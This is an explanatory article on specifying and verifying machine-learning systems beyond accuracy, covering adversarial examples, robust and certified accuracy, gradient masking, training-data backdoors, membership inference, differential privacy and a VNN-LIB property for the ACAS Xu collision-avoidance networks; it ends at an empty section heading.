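# Specifying and verifying machine-learning systems: security measures beyond accuracy

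## Why accuracy does not show that a system is secure

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Developers usually judge them by accuracy, the share of right answers on a test set of examples kept out of training. Specification and verification add two steps that are routine in other branches of engineering. Engineers first state precisely what the system must do, then check that it does so, even when someone chooses inputs to make it fail.

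An image classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail when an attacker alters them slightly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand attack, includes one network with standard training as a point of reference. The network sorts small colour photographs from the widely used CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and truck. It classifies 94.78 percent of the test photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.0 percent when an attack program can change each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Smaller changes can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), another undefended CIFAR-10 classifier got about 56 percent of the photographs right when each value could change by at most 1, and about 5 percent when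 each could change by at most 3.

Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described them in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the barely perceptible change to an image that would most increase a network's error, and found that the same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data. An attacker can therefore use a substitute network to prepare an attack without access to the victim's network. Adversarial examples can also work in the physical world. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), mentions images that still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed, and 3D-printed objects that fooled a classifier from many angles.

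Researchers only partly understand why networks behave like this. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes it to networks responding almost linearly to small changes, so that many tiny effects add up. The theory paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still refers only to "some attempts to explain the phenomenon".

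### An average and a worst case

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed function. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, no longer change. Mądry and colleagues write loss(θ, x, y) for a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, where θ stands for the weights, x for the input and y for the right answer. The developer chooses θ so that the loss is small on average. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a change δ, within a permitted set Δ, that makes the loss on x + δ as large as possible. Ordinary training and testing concern

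average over (x, y) of loss(θ, x, y),

while resistance to this attacker depends on

average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Ordinary training does not account for the highest loss an attacker can cause by making allowed changes to an input. Mądry and colleagues conclude that failures under attack are unsurprising, because developers hoped for robustness without optimising for it.

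Suppose a manufacturer buys bolts and asks its suppliers to upload a photograph of each one. Each photograph has 100 grey pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds the products to get a score. It answers "cracked" if the score is above zero and "intact" otherwise. Half of the weights are +0.1 and half are −0.1. One cracked bolt gets a score of 0.2, so the classifier answers correctly.

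Its supplier knows the weights and edits the file, changing each pixel by at most 0.03, which is a little less than 8 steps out of 255. The best edit darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, which follows from the derivation that Mądry and colleagues give for linear models. Each pixel then lowers the score by 0.003, and all hundred together lower it by 0.3 (assuming that no pixel is too dark or too bright to change by the full 0.03). The score drops from 0.2 to −0.1, and the classifier passes a cracked bolt.

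Suppose instead that electrical noise in the camera moves each pixel up or down by 0.03 at random. Most of the shifts cancel, so the total typically changes by about 0.03, and it drops by 0.2 in fewer than one in a billion photographs. The gap between deliberate and random changes also widens with the size of the image, because the largest possible change in the total grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical random change grows only with its square root. The ratio between them is 10 for the bolt photographs and about 55 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Deep networks are not linear, but Mądry and colleagues describe the same pattern in them, with random noise rarely producing an adversarial example and a calculated direction producing many.

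Accuracy depends only on which side of zero each score falls on. Suppose the bolt classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test photographs right, an accuracy of 95 percent. At that accuracy, an attacker with a budget of 0.03 per pixel cannot change any of the 950 correct answers if their scores all lie further than 0.3 from zero, but can change every one if the scores all lie closer than that.

A buyer who ranks systems by accuracy alone will often rank less secure systems above more secure ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended image classifiers with undefended ones. Where the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture without defences was known, the defended versions scored 4 to 14 percentage points lower on average, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack.

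### Stating what the system must withstand

The claim "the bolt classifier is secure" is too vague to check without a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, can change and wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, provides a common vocabulary for threat models. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The OECD's catalogue entry on the taxonomy describes the goals as violations of a system's availability, integrity or privacy. The bolt supplier attacks integrity. He knows the weights, can edit his own photographs by 0.03 per pixel, and wants the classifier's answer to change from "cracked" to "intact".

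The threat model defines the perturbation set, which contains every altered version of an input that the attacker could submit. For one bolt photograph, this set is a 100-dimensional box centred on the original and 0.06 wide in each dimension. A specification defines precisely which inputs the system must handle and what conditions its outputs must meet. Each checkable condition in the specification is a property. One property for the bolt classifier is that no edit within the box changes its output from "cracked" to "intact".

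A classifier that answers "cracked" to every photograph also has this property, but it is useless. The specification therefore needs a second property that requires correct answers for unaltered bolts, which makes accuracy one of several requirements.

### Proofs, tests and confidence bounds

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a trained model for every input in a set. For the bolt classifier, it only needs to add up the absolute values of the weights, multiply the sum by 0.03, and compare the result, 0.3, with the score. A cracked bolt that scores 0.5 cannot fall below 0.2, so the property holds for that photograph under all infinitely many permitted edits. For the bolt that scores 0.2, the same calculation yields a counterexample, a specific input that violates the property.

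A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. The one-line verifier is both. A cruder program that used only the fact that no weight is larger than 0.2 in size would be sound but incomplete. It would put the largest possible drop at 0.6 and fail to prove the property for the bolt that scores 0.5, although the property is true there. A program that tried 1,000 random edits and printed "proved" if none changed the answer would be unsound, because it would almost certainly approve the bolt that scores 0.2, for which the property is false. Deep networks chain many weighted sums with a nonlinear step after each, so a one-line verifier is not enough for them, and verifiers have to trade precision against running time.

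A test runs the system on particular inputs. One failure refutes the property being tested, but finding no failures may only mean that the tester searched badly. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples*, the same undefended classifier scored between about 5 and about 60 percent under a budget of three steps, depending on the attack. Results also vary for defended networks. One entry on RobustBench kept 18.50 percent accuracy under the leaderboard's standard set of attacks and 7.40 percent under a more persistent one.

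Tests therefore tend to flatter a system, and sound proofs tend to undersell it. Together they can pin down the truth. For one small network on the same leaderboard, a proof covers 32.24 percent of the test photographs and 32.64 percent survive attack, so the real share lies in that narrow gap. (The network pays for this with an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73 percent.)

Proofs like these cover particular photographs, but the manufacturer cares about next month's bolts, so it also needs statistics. A confidence bound is a limit on an unknown rate, computed from a sample by a method that is wrong at most a stated share of the time. Suppose the manufacturer draws 1,000 photographs of cracked bolts at random and the verifier proves the property for every one. The manufacturer can then conclude, by a method that is wrong at most one time in twenty, that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such photographs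 lack the property.

The bound is useful only if it limits the rate of the event that matters. Suppose the manufacturer instead adds random noise 1,000 times to the photograph of the bolt that scores 0.2, and the answer never changes. The same calculation shows that fewer than 0.3 percent of noisy copies fool the classifier. But the supplier does not edit at random, so this bound does not limit how often the supplier's edits succeed. Neither bound carries over to photographs from a different source. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), which came out of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), lists reliance on input assumptions that may not hold in use among the main weaknesses of probabilistic guarantees.

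### Where the question was posed

Research on adversarial examples was about six years old when US government agencies took up the wider question of how to specify a secure AI system, at a workshop at the University of Maryland on 4–6 June 2019. John Launchbury of the company Galois and Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University co-chaired it. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), a summary from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, states that securing AI systems includes "understanding what it means for them to 'be secure.'"

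The detailed report followed in June 2020, and Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020) to the US Army Research Office contains its text. The participants asked for techniques that specify both what a system should do and how it should respond under adversarial manipulation. They thought logic alone would not suffice, because every component of an AI system involves noise and uncertainty, so they suggested methods that give statistical bounds. They also wanted researchers to reason backwards from a system's risks to the inputs that matter, rather than wait for random inputs. They added that the metrics for trustworthy decisions would differ from the average-case measures in the existing literature.

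One proposal from the workshop was a "building code" for AI, a set of guidelines for assembling systems that would account for the goals of the whole system, the goals of each component and the threat model. As with building codes for houses, the rules could come from theory or hard experience. The participants did not write any of these rules because they considered a prescriptive task list outside the scope of a workshop. The report is therefore better evidence of what experts thought was missing than of how to supply it.

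McDaniel was also among the contributors when American and German researchers returned to the subject two years later. McDaniel, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning Vision Document*, written for the NSF and its German counterpart, the DFG, were more specific about the obstacles:

- Property identification: nobody had settled which properties of a model are worth verifying, or in what formal language to write them.
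- Scalability: the best verification techniques could handle only small models, at a time when several companies already had models with billions of parameters.
- Market incentives: users of machine learning had little reason to pay for robust and verifiable models.
- Consuming verified models: buyers could not easily tell what a proved property meant for liability or for compliance with regulations.

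The bolt classifier avoids only the scalability problem, because its proof takes one line. The manufacturer still has to decide whether 0.03 per pixel is the right perturbation budget, and a court might still question whether the proof is relevant to a bolt that broke.

Critics of this research object most strongly to the choice of budget. McDaniel and colleagues called the lack of agreement on realistic threat models one of the most controversial matters in the field, and doubted that a universal attacker model would emerge. Participants in the 2025 NSF workshop described many robustness methods as working within narrow and artificial threat models, while real images change through rain, fog or tampering with the scene. The 2019 participants had also warned that an analysis that ignores the application's constraints can be too pessimistic. If the manufacturer took the photographs itself,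 the supplier could not edit pixels, and the failure at 0.03 would matter much less. But where an attacker can make the small edits, a system that fails on that set of edits also fails on every larger set that includes it. A system that withstands the small set may still fail on a larger one.

Later workshops repeated much of the list. At a July 2022 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Stanford colleagues, experts recommended that governments go beyond writing standards and provide test beds or enable audits. The 2025 workshop report *Science of Safe AI* cites an annual competition for neural-network verifiers with shared benchmarks, which is real progress on tools. The workshop's participants still reported serious problems of scale, asked for better specification languages, and thought that industry gave safety a lower priority because safety is hard to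 make money from.

### The order of work

The bolt manufacturer first decides which measures matter besides accuracy, such as the share of cracked bolts that keep their label under the permitted edits. It then writes the specification, including the operational domain, which is the set of bolts, cameras and lighting conditions for which the specification holds. This must come before verification because the specification defines what a verifier has to prove.

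Testing covers whatever the verifier cannot prove or disprove, using random samples to represent ordinary use and deliberate attacks to represent hostile suppliers. The manufacturer must then combine the two kinds of evidence in an acceptance test, the agreed check that determines whether it may use the delivered system. The justification for treating a pass as sufficient is an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets a stated claim in a stated setting.

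A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the running system and intervenes when a condition fails, for instance when photographs start to arrive from a camera that the specification does not cover. Retraining changes the weights, so a proof about the old weights does not apply to the new ones.

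## Choosing what to measure besides accuracy

Each security measure tracks a particular harm, so the choice starts with the harm a buyer wants to prevent. An attacker may alter the inputs to a finished system, plant bad examples in its training data, or use the system to find out whose records that data contains. A system that resists one of these attacks may still be vulnerable to the others.

### Altered inputs

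Suppose a test set contains n photographs. The bolt manufacturer would most like to know the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of photographs that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. If f(x) is the classifier's answer to input x, and y and Δ are again the right answer and the set of allowed changes, then

worst-case accuracy = (number of photographs with f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ) / n.

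For a deep network, the exact calculation can take impractically long. Engineers therefore measure two other quantities, one on each side of it:

robust accuracy = (number of photographs that the classifier still gets right after a named attack) / n

certified accuracy = (number of photographs that the classifier gets right and for which a sound verifier proves that no δ in Δ changes the answer) / n.

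Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, because the verifier may fail to find a proof for some photographs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Robust accuracy is an upper bound, because the attack may miss an allowed change that causes a misclassification.

The gap between the two bounds varies greatly from network to network. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 in each colour value. They trained the first on adversarial examples. It had 41.99 percent robust accuracy, but their verifier could not prove the property for any of the first ten photographs within a limit of 1,000 seconds. They trained the second to be easy to verify as well, and it had 36.69 percent robust accuracy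 and 35.84 percent certified accuracy. The second network's worst-case accuracy is therefore known to within one percentage point, while the first's could be almost anything up to 41.99 percent. These figures do not show which network is harder to fool. Making the second network easier to verify also lowered its ordinary accuracy, which was 53.69 percent against 73.55 percent for the first.

Some authors report the share of inputs with a proof of robustness without checking whether the answers are right. A classifier that answers "cracked" to everything would score 100 percent on that measure. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports one calculation for a CIFAR-10 network in which 46.12 percent of the test photographs had a proof, but only 35.95 percent had both a proof and a correct answer.

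Attack success rate is another common measure, and it usually counts only the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack:

attack success rate = (number of correct answers that the attack changes to wrong ones) / (number of correct answers before the attack) = 1 − robust accuracy / accuracy.

This can reverse a ranking. The formula gives 42.9 percent for the first network that Melis and colleagues trained and 31.7 percent for the second. The second looks safer by this measure because the formula excludes the photographs it got wrong before the attack, but it gives fewer right answers under attack. A buyer who sees only a success rate should also ask for the ordinary accuracy.

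None of these measures distinguishes between kinds of error. Passing a cracked bolt is much worse than rejecting an intact one, so the manufacturer should calculate each measure for cracked bolts alone.

### How gradient masking inflates robust accuracy

Many strong attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how much the loss rises or falls when each pixel changes slightly. A developer can make the gradient useless to these attacks without making the classifier safer, and researchers call this gradient masking.

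Suppose the developer of the bolt classifier adds a final step that turns every positive score into exactly 1 and every other score into exactly 0. A tiny change to a pixel now almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient leaves the image unchanged. Robust accuracy measured with this attack therefore equals the ordinary accuracy of 95 percent. But the supplier can still get the cracked bolt passed by darkening and brightening the same pixels as before.

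Milder cases occur among published defences. MeanSparse is an operator that developers add to a trained network to remove small variations in its internal values. Adding it to the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks. A stronger attack, which used a smooth substitute for the operator when calculating gradients, reduced the figure to 73.10 percent. For a second CIFAR-10 network, the figure rose from 71.07 to 72.08 percent, then fell to 68.94 percent under the stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figure was 42.66 percent without the operator. With it, RobustBench lists 44.78 percent under AutoAttack and 42.25 percent under the stronger attack. The apparent gain disappeared in all three cases once the attack took account of the operator,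 although all of these figures are upper bounds and so do not prove that the operator does harm.

Gradient masking cannot inflate certified accuracy, because a sound proof does not depend on whether an attack finds anything. Attacks can also help check the proofs, because if an attack succeeds on an input that has a proof, either the verifier or the program that runs the network contains a mistake.

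### Current scores

A score means little without the size of the allowed change. Researchers mostly use two kinds of limit. The first, written ℓ∞, caps the change to each colour value separately, as in "8/255". The second, written ℓ2, caps the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 limit of 0.75 lets an attacker change one colour value by 0.75 or spread the change thinly over the whole image. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, it comes to about 3.5 steps out of 255 per value. A limit of 1.5 on an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels comes to about one step. (ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.)

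The highest CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench that has held up under stronger attacks belongs to a 2024 network, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks first. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard had no model newer than 2024, so better networks may exist elsewhere. The model he ranks first on ImageNet uses MeanSparse, and he reports only its AutoAttack score, 62.12 percent. That score may be a point or more too high, since MeanSparse's scores on the two CIFAR collections proved too high.

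Among the training methods whose results Melis and colleagues compiled for the ℓ∞ limit, SortNet had the highest certified accuracy at 8/255. SortNet is a specialised design whose output can change by no more than its input does. Networks of the usual design reached 35.84 percent. For the ℓ2 limit, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports that its method had the best certified accuracy of those it compared. The method adds random noise to the input, and guarantees for methods of this kind typically hold with a stated probability.

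| Images | Largest allowed change | Evidence | Score | Accuracy without attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | attack | 73.71% | 93.68% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | proof | 40.39% | 54.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | proof | 65.08% | 79.21% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | total length 0.75 | proof, using noise | 44.3% | – | *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness* |
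| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | attack | 62.12% | 78.80% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | total length 1.5 | proof, using noise | 32.7% | – | *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness* |

The first two rows describe different networks, so the leading network's true worst-case accuracy could lie outside the range of 40.39 to 73.71 percent. But the comparison shows how much accuracy developers currently give up to get proofs at this perturbation size.

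The ImageNet figure for proofs is probably not the best available. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models (image generators that can also remove noise) still beat its method on ImageNet, but take 9 to 12 times as long to run. Guarantees that do not depend on probability have also improved. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled networks with such guarantees to between one and two billion parameters and gained up to 8 percentage points of certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier networks of that kind, at an ℓ2 limit of 1.

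### What real attackers do, and what it costs them

Critics object that real attackers seldom make small changes to pixels, and the evidence partly supports them. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of the CSET and Stanford workshop, states that attacks on deep learning had mostly occurred in research settings, with some evidence of hackers exploiting weaknesses in real systems. But people have been evading spam filters for decades. The workshop participants expected attacks to be most common where defeating a model brings money or a strategic advantage. They also thought it hard to say what counts as an attack, since someone who wears sunglasses to avoid face recognition has altered the input on purpose, but few people would call that hacking.

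Most pixel attacks in the scores above also assume the attacker knows the network's weights. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested attacks with and without that knowledge on four defended ImageNet classifiers. AutoAttack, which uses the weights, succeeded on about 26 to 28 percent of images. An attack that could only submit images and observe the output succeeded on about 9 percent, and three attacks prepared on substitute networks succeeded on roughly 1 percent or less. The defence that did best against AutoAttack did worse than other leading defences against attackers without the weights. It combined a robust network with an ordinary one, and attacks prepared on ordinary substitutes worked against the ordinary half. A buyer who keeps the weights secret could therefore pick the wrong defence by following an AutoAttack ranking.

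*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also cites the complaint that AutoAttack changes images so much that a separate program can easily detect the changes. If the buyer runs such a detector in front of the classifier, the test should cover both together and let the attacker try to evade both.

The attacker's cost is a measure that also works for attacks other than pixel changes. For a budget b, in queries, hours or money,

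success within budget b = (number of inputs on which the attack succeeds at a cost of at most b) / (number of inputs attacked).

Suppose the bolt supplier cannot edit files but can photograph a cracked bolt as often as he likes, turning it a little each time. If each photograph has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, he needs 20 photographs on average to get a pass, and he has a 64 percent chance of getting one within 20 attempts. At ten seconds per photograph, a pass takes him a little over three minutes on average. The manufacturer can use these measures to compare defences that leave the classifier unchanged. For instance, accepting only two photographs per bolt would cut his chance of getting the bolt passed to just under 10 percent, but robust accuracy would stay the same because it depends only on the classifier.

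The cost of an attack is harder to establish than accuracy. It falls when someone publishes a better attack program, and an attacker who has developed one successful method can often reuse it for very little. The cost also matters little to an attacker who is willing to pay it. The manufacturer should therefore measure cost for the attacks that its suppliers could plausibly carry out, and use robust and certified accuracy wherever suppliers can submit edited files.

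### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to the training data may teach the system a hidden rule, known as a backdoor. Suppose a supplier contributes photographs of cracked bolts marked with a small dot of blue paint, all labelled "intact". The classifier may learn that blue paint means "intact" and still classify ordinary bolts correctly. Measuring its accuracy on unpainted bolts alone would not reveal the backdoor.

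To measure the harm, a tester adds the trigger, here the blue dot, to test inputs whose right label differs from the one that the attacker wants:

backdoor success rate = (number of these inputs that get the attacker's label) / (number of these inputs).

If 380 of 400 painted, cracked bolts pass as intact, the backdoor success rate is 95 percent. The tester should also count how many of the same bolts pass without paint. If 20 do, ordinary error accounts for 5 percentage points of that rate.

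This measure requires the tester to know the trigger. It is useful in research, where the same people plant the backdoor and test the defence, but a buyer usually does not know the trigger.

A certified tolerance covers all triggers at once by limiting how many training examples the attacker controls. For each test input, it is a number k such that no addition or removal of up to k training examples can change the answer. The corresponding measure is

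certified accuracy at k = (number of test inputs with a correct answer and a proved tolerance of at least k) / n.

Voting is one way to get such a proof. The developer assigns each training photograph to one of 50 groups by a fixed rule that depends only on that photograph, trains a separate classifier on each group, and has the 50 classifiers vote. Adding or removing one photograph affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 36 classifiers vote "cracked" and 14 vote "intact". Ten changed votes would still leave 26 against 24, so adding or removing ten photographs cannot change the answer, but an eleventh could produce a tie.

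The guarantee is useful only if its assumed limit on the attacker is realistic. A tolerance of ten photographs helps little if the supplier contributed a thousand. Smaller groups produce more votes but weaker classifiers. If all 50 classifiers start from the same downloaded model, someone who has poisoned that model can change every vote, and the proof does not cover this attack.

### Leaked training data

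A trained model can also reveal information about its training data. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the records of patients with a certain illness. Anyone who can establish that a particular person's record was in the training set then knows that the person has the illness. This is called membership inference, and two rates describe how well an attacker does it:

true-positive rate = (number of training records that the attacker identifies as such) / (number of training records tested)

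false-positive rate = (number of other records that the attacker wrongly takes for training records) / (number of other records tested).

An attacker's overall accuracy at identifying training records is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 1,000 patients' records used in training and 1,000 other people's records. The first attack picks out 600 training records and 500 of the others. It is right 55 percent of the time, but anyone it picks out is only slightly more likely than not to be a patient. The second picks out 10 training records and none of the others. Its accuracy is only 50.5 percent, yet it exposes ten patients with near certainty. Testers should report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent. By that measure, the second attack reaches at least 1 percent.

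Even so, the result depends on the attack, and a better attack may expose more patients. It also measures only membership, although some models reveal the contents of records too.

Differential privacy limits what any attack on membership can achieve. It is a property of the training procedure, which must involve some randomness. Take two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. The procedure has differential privacy with parameters ε and δ if, for every such choice,

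P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ.

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, often less than one in a hundred thousand, and is unrelated to the δ that stands for a change to an input. A small ε means the model would probably have turned out much the same without any one patient's data. To get a small ε, developers usually limit how far a single record can move the weights in each training step, then add enough random noise to hide a movement of that size.

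If S contains all the models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training set", the definition turns into a limit on the attack:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, no attacker can exceed a true-positive rate of about 0.27 percent. With ε = 8 and the same false-positive rate, the formula gives a limit of almost 3, which doesn't restrict the attacker because no rate can exceed 1. A developer who advertises differential privacy without giving ε therefore promises very little.

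The same inequality lets an auditor estimate ε by attack. Ignoring δ, it becomes

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a particular record and 1,000 without it, and an attack reports that the record was in the training data for 50 of the first group and none of the second. The observed false-positive rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. With at least 95 percent confidence, the false-positive rate is at most 0.37 percent and the true-positive rate is at least 3.7 percent. The ratio of these bounds is about 10, so ε is at least the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.3.

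A mathematical analysis of the training procedure gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the developer has proved that ε is at most 8 and the audit gives a lower bound of 2.3, the true value lies between 2.3 and 8. If the developer claims that ε = 1, the same audit is strong evidence of a mistake in the proof or the program. For accuracy, a proof gives the lower bound (certified accuracy) and an attack gives the upper bound (robust accuracy). The bounds are reversed only because high accuracy is good and high ε is bad.

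A low ε does not prevent every privacy harm. The guarantee applies to one record, so a patient with 20 records gets a much weaker guarantee of 20ε (and a larger δ). A low ε also does not stop a model from revealing general facts, such as a link between a job and an illness, that an employer could use against people who are not in the data. The added noise usually lowers accuracy, and the clinic has to weigh that loss against the protection.

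### Choosing between two detectors

Most buyers have to trade one measure against another. Suppose a company wants to screen uploaded files for malicious software and has two candidates. Detector A has 99 percent accuracy on ordinary files and 10 percent on files that an attacker has altered. Detector B has 95 percent and 70 percent. If p is the share of files that attackers have altered, the overall accuracies are

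A: 0.99 × (1 − p) + 0.10 × p = 0.99 − 0.89p

B: 0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.70 × p = 0.95 − 0.25p.

Detector B is better when 0.95 − 0.25p is greater than 0.99 − 0.89p, which is true when p is above 0.04 / 0.64, or 6.25 percent.

The same calculation works for the best undefended image classifiers in Bunzel's comparison, which have accuracies of 99.50 percent on CIFAR-10 and 91.00 percent on ImageNet. If these models misclassify every attacked input, the leading defended networks in the table above are more accurate overall once attacks make up more than about 7 percent of inputs on CIFAR-10 and about 16 percent on ImageNet. Few organisations face that many attacks, which helps explain why buyers have shown little interest in robust models.

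But this treats all errors as equally costly. If a mistake on an altered file costs the company k times as much as a mistake on an ordinary one, detector B is better when

p > 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.60k).

The threshold falls from 6.25 percent to about 0.7 percent when k = 10. A missed malicious program can easily do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, so detector B may be the better choice even when attacks are rare.

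The robust accuracies of 10 and 70 percent are also only upper bounds. Suppose a verifier proves that detector B withstands all allowed changes on 30 percent of files, and nobody has proved anything about detector A. If errors again count equally, the threshold is 5.4 percent if A's true figure is 0 and B's is 70, and 16.7 percent if A's is 10 and B's is 30. If p is between those two thresholds, the company can't choose on this basis without a stronger attack on B or a better proof.

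The company also has to estimate p, which may depend on which detector it chooses. Once attackers learn that detector A is easy to fool, they will probably send it more altered files, so an estimate from past traffic may be too low.

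## Writing a specification that a tool can check

To write a specification, the bolt manufacturer must turn "the classifier should resist dishonest suppliers" into conditions on pixels and scores. The work has four steps:

1. State the harm. Here, a cracked bolt passes inspection.
2. Fix the operational domain and the threat model. The manufacturer accepts one type of bolt, photographed with an approved camera in even light, and assumes that a supplier can change each pixel by up to 0.03.
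3. Translate both into conditions on inputs and outputs. If every pixel lies within 0.03 of its value in a given photograph of a cracked bolt, the score must stay above zero.
4. Test the specification itself, because a verifier will also prove a property that is badly written or beside the point.

### Five kinds of property

Five forms recur in published specifications. In the table, f and g are trained models, s is a classifier's score, D is the operational domain, and ε is the largest allowed change to each input value.

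| Property | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | f(x) is the right answer for every x within ε of a labelled input x₀ | No small edit gets this cracked bolt passed |
| Global robustness | s(x) and s(x′) differ by at most c for all x and x′ in D that lie within ε of each other | No small edit to any photograph moves the score by more than 0.3 |
| Monotonicity | f(x′) ≤ f(x) whenever x′ equals x except that one chosen input is larger | More wear never lengthens a part's estimated life |
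| If-then range | a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every x between the limits l and u | Normal readings give an estimate of 100 to 200 hours |
| Agreement | f(x) and g(x) differ by at most c for every x in D | A retrained model behaves almost like the old one |

Local robustness concerns one labelled input at a time, so a specification based on 1,000 photographs contains 1,000 such properties. Global robustness also covers photographs that nobody has taken yet, but it cannot require that the label never changes. An engineer could turn a picture of an intact bolt into one of a cracked bolt in steps smaller than 0.03 per pixel. A classifier that labels the first and last pictures correctly must change its label at some step, so it gives two almost identical pictures different labels.

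The table therefore limits the score instead of the label. The bolt classifier has this property with c = 0.3, which is the most the permitted edits can move its score. This means a single proof covers every photograph that scores above 0.3.

### One property in words, mathematics and code

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked properties of 45 networks from an early prototype, and other researchers have reused those properties since. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best action (*DeepSafe*, 2017).

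One of the properties concerns a head-on encounter. In words, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) gives the numbers, and *UR4NNV* (2024) gives the units, which are feet, radians and feet per second. Let ρ be the distance to the intruder, θ its direction as seen from the aircraft, ψ its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and v_own and v_int the two speeds. If y₀ is the score for "clear of conflict" and y₁ to y₄ are the other scores, the property is that

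min(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄) < y₀

for every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960.

A heading of 3.10 radians is almost 180 degrees, so the two aircraft are flying towards each other. A specification also has to name the networks it applies to. Researchers tested this property on 42 of the 45 networks.

VNN-LIB is the standard language for giving such properties to a verifier. A file in the language is called a query, and it consists mainly of assertions, with each operator written before the two things it compares. In version 1.0 of the language, X_0 to X_4 stand for the inputs and Y_0 to Y_4 for the outputs, and the assertions for this property are:

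```
; a head-on encounter
(assert (>= X_0 1500))    ; distance
(assert (<= X_0 1800))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.06))   ; direction of the intruder
(assert (<= X_1 0.06))
(assert (>= X_2 3.10))    ; heading of the intruder
(assert (>= X_3 980))     ; own speed
(assert (>= X_4 960))     ; speed of the intruder

; "clear of conflict" has the lowest score
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
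(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The last four lines state the opposite of what the engineer wants, because a query describes a counterexample. The verifier looks for an input that makes every assertion true. If it finds one, it reports the query as satisfiable, and the network lacks the property. If it proves that none exists, it reports the query as unsatisfiable, and the network has the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same convention for the annual contest between verifiers. A query for local robustness joins its output conditions with "or" instead of "and", because an attack succeeds if any wrong class scores higher than the right one.

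Writing the query requires decisions that the sentence in words left open. A tie between "clear of conflict" and another advisory counts as a violation with "<=" but not with "<". The query also has no upper limit on either speed. Many verifiers need one, which the engineer should take from the operational domain. Published versions of ACAS Xu properties do not always set realistic limits. For a property about distant, slow intruders, *SpecRepair* (2021) gives a range for the intruder's speed from minus infinity to 60, which includes impossible negative speeds.

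### From a requirement to a property

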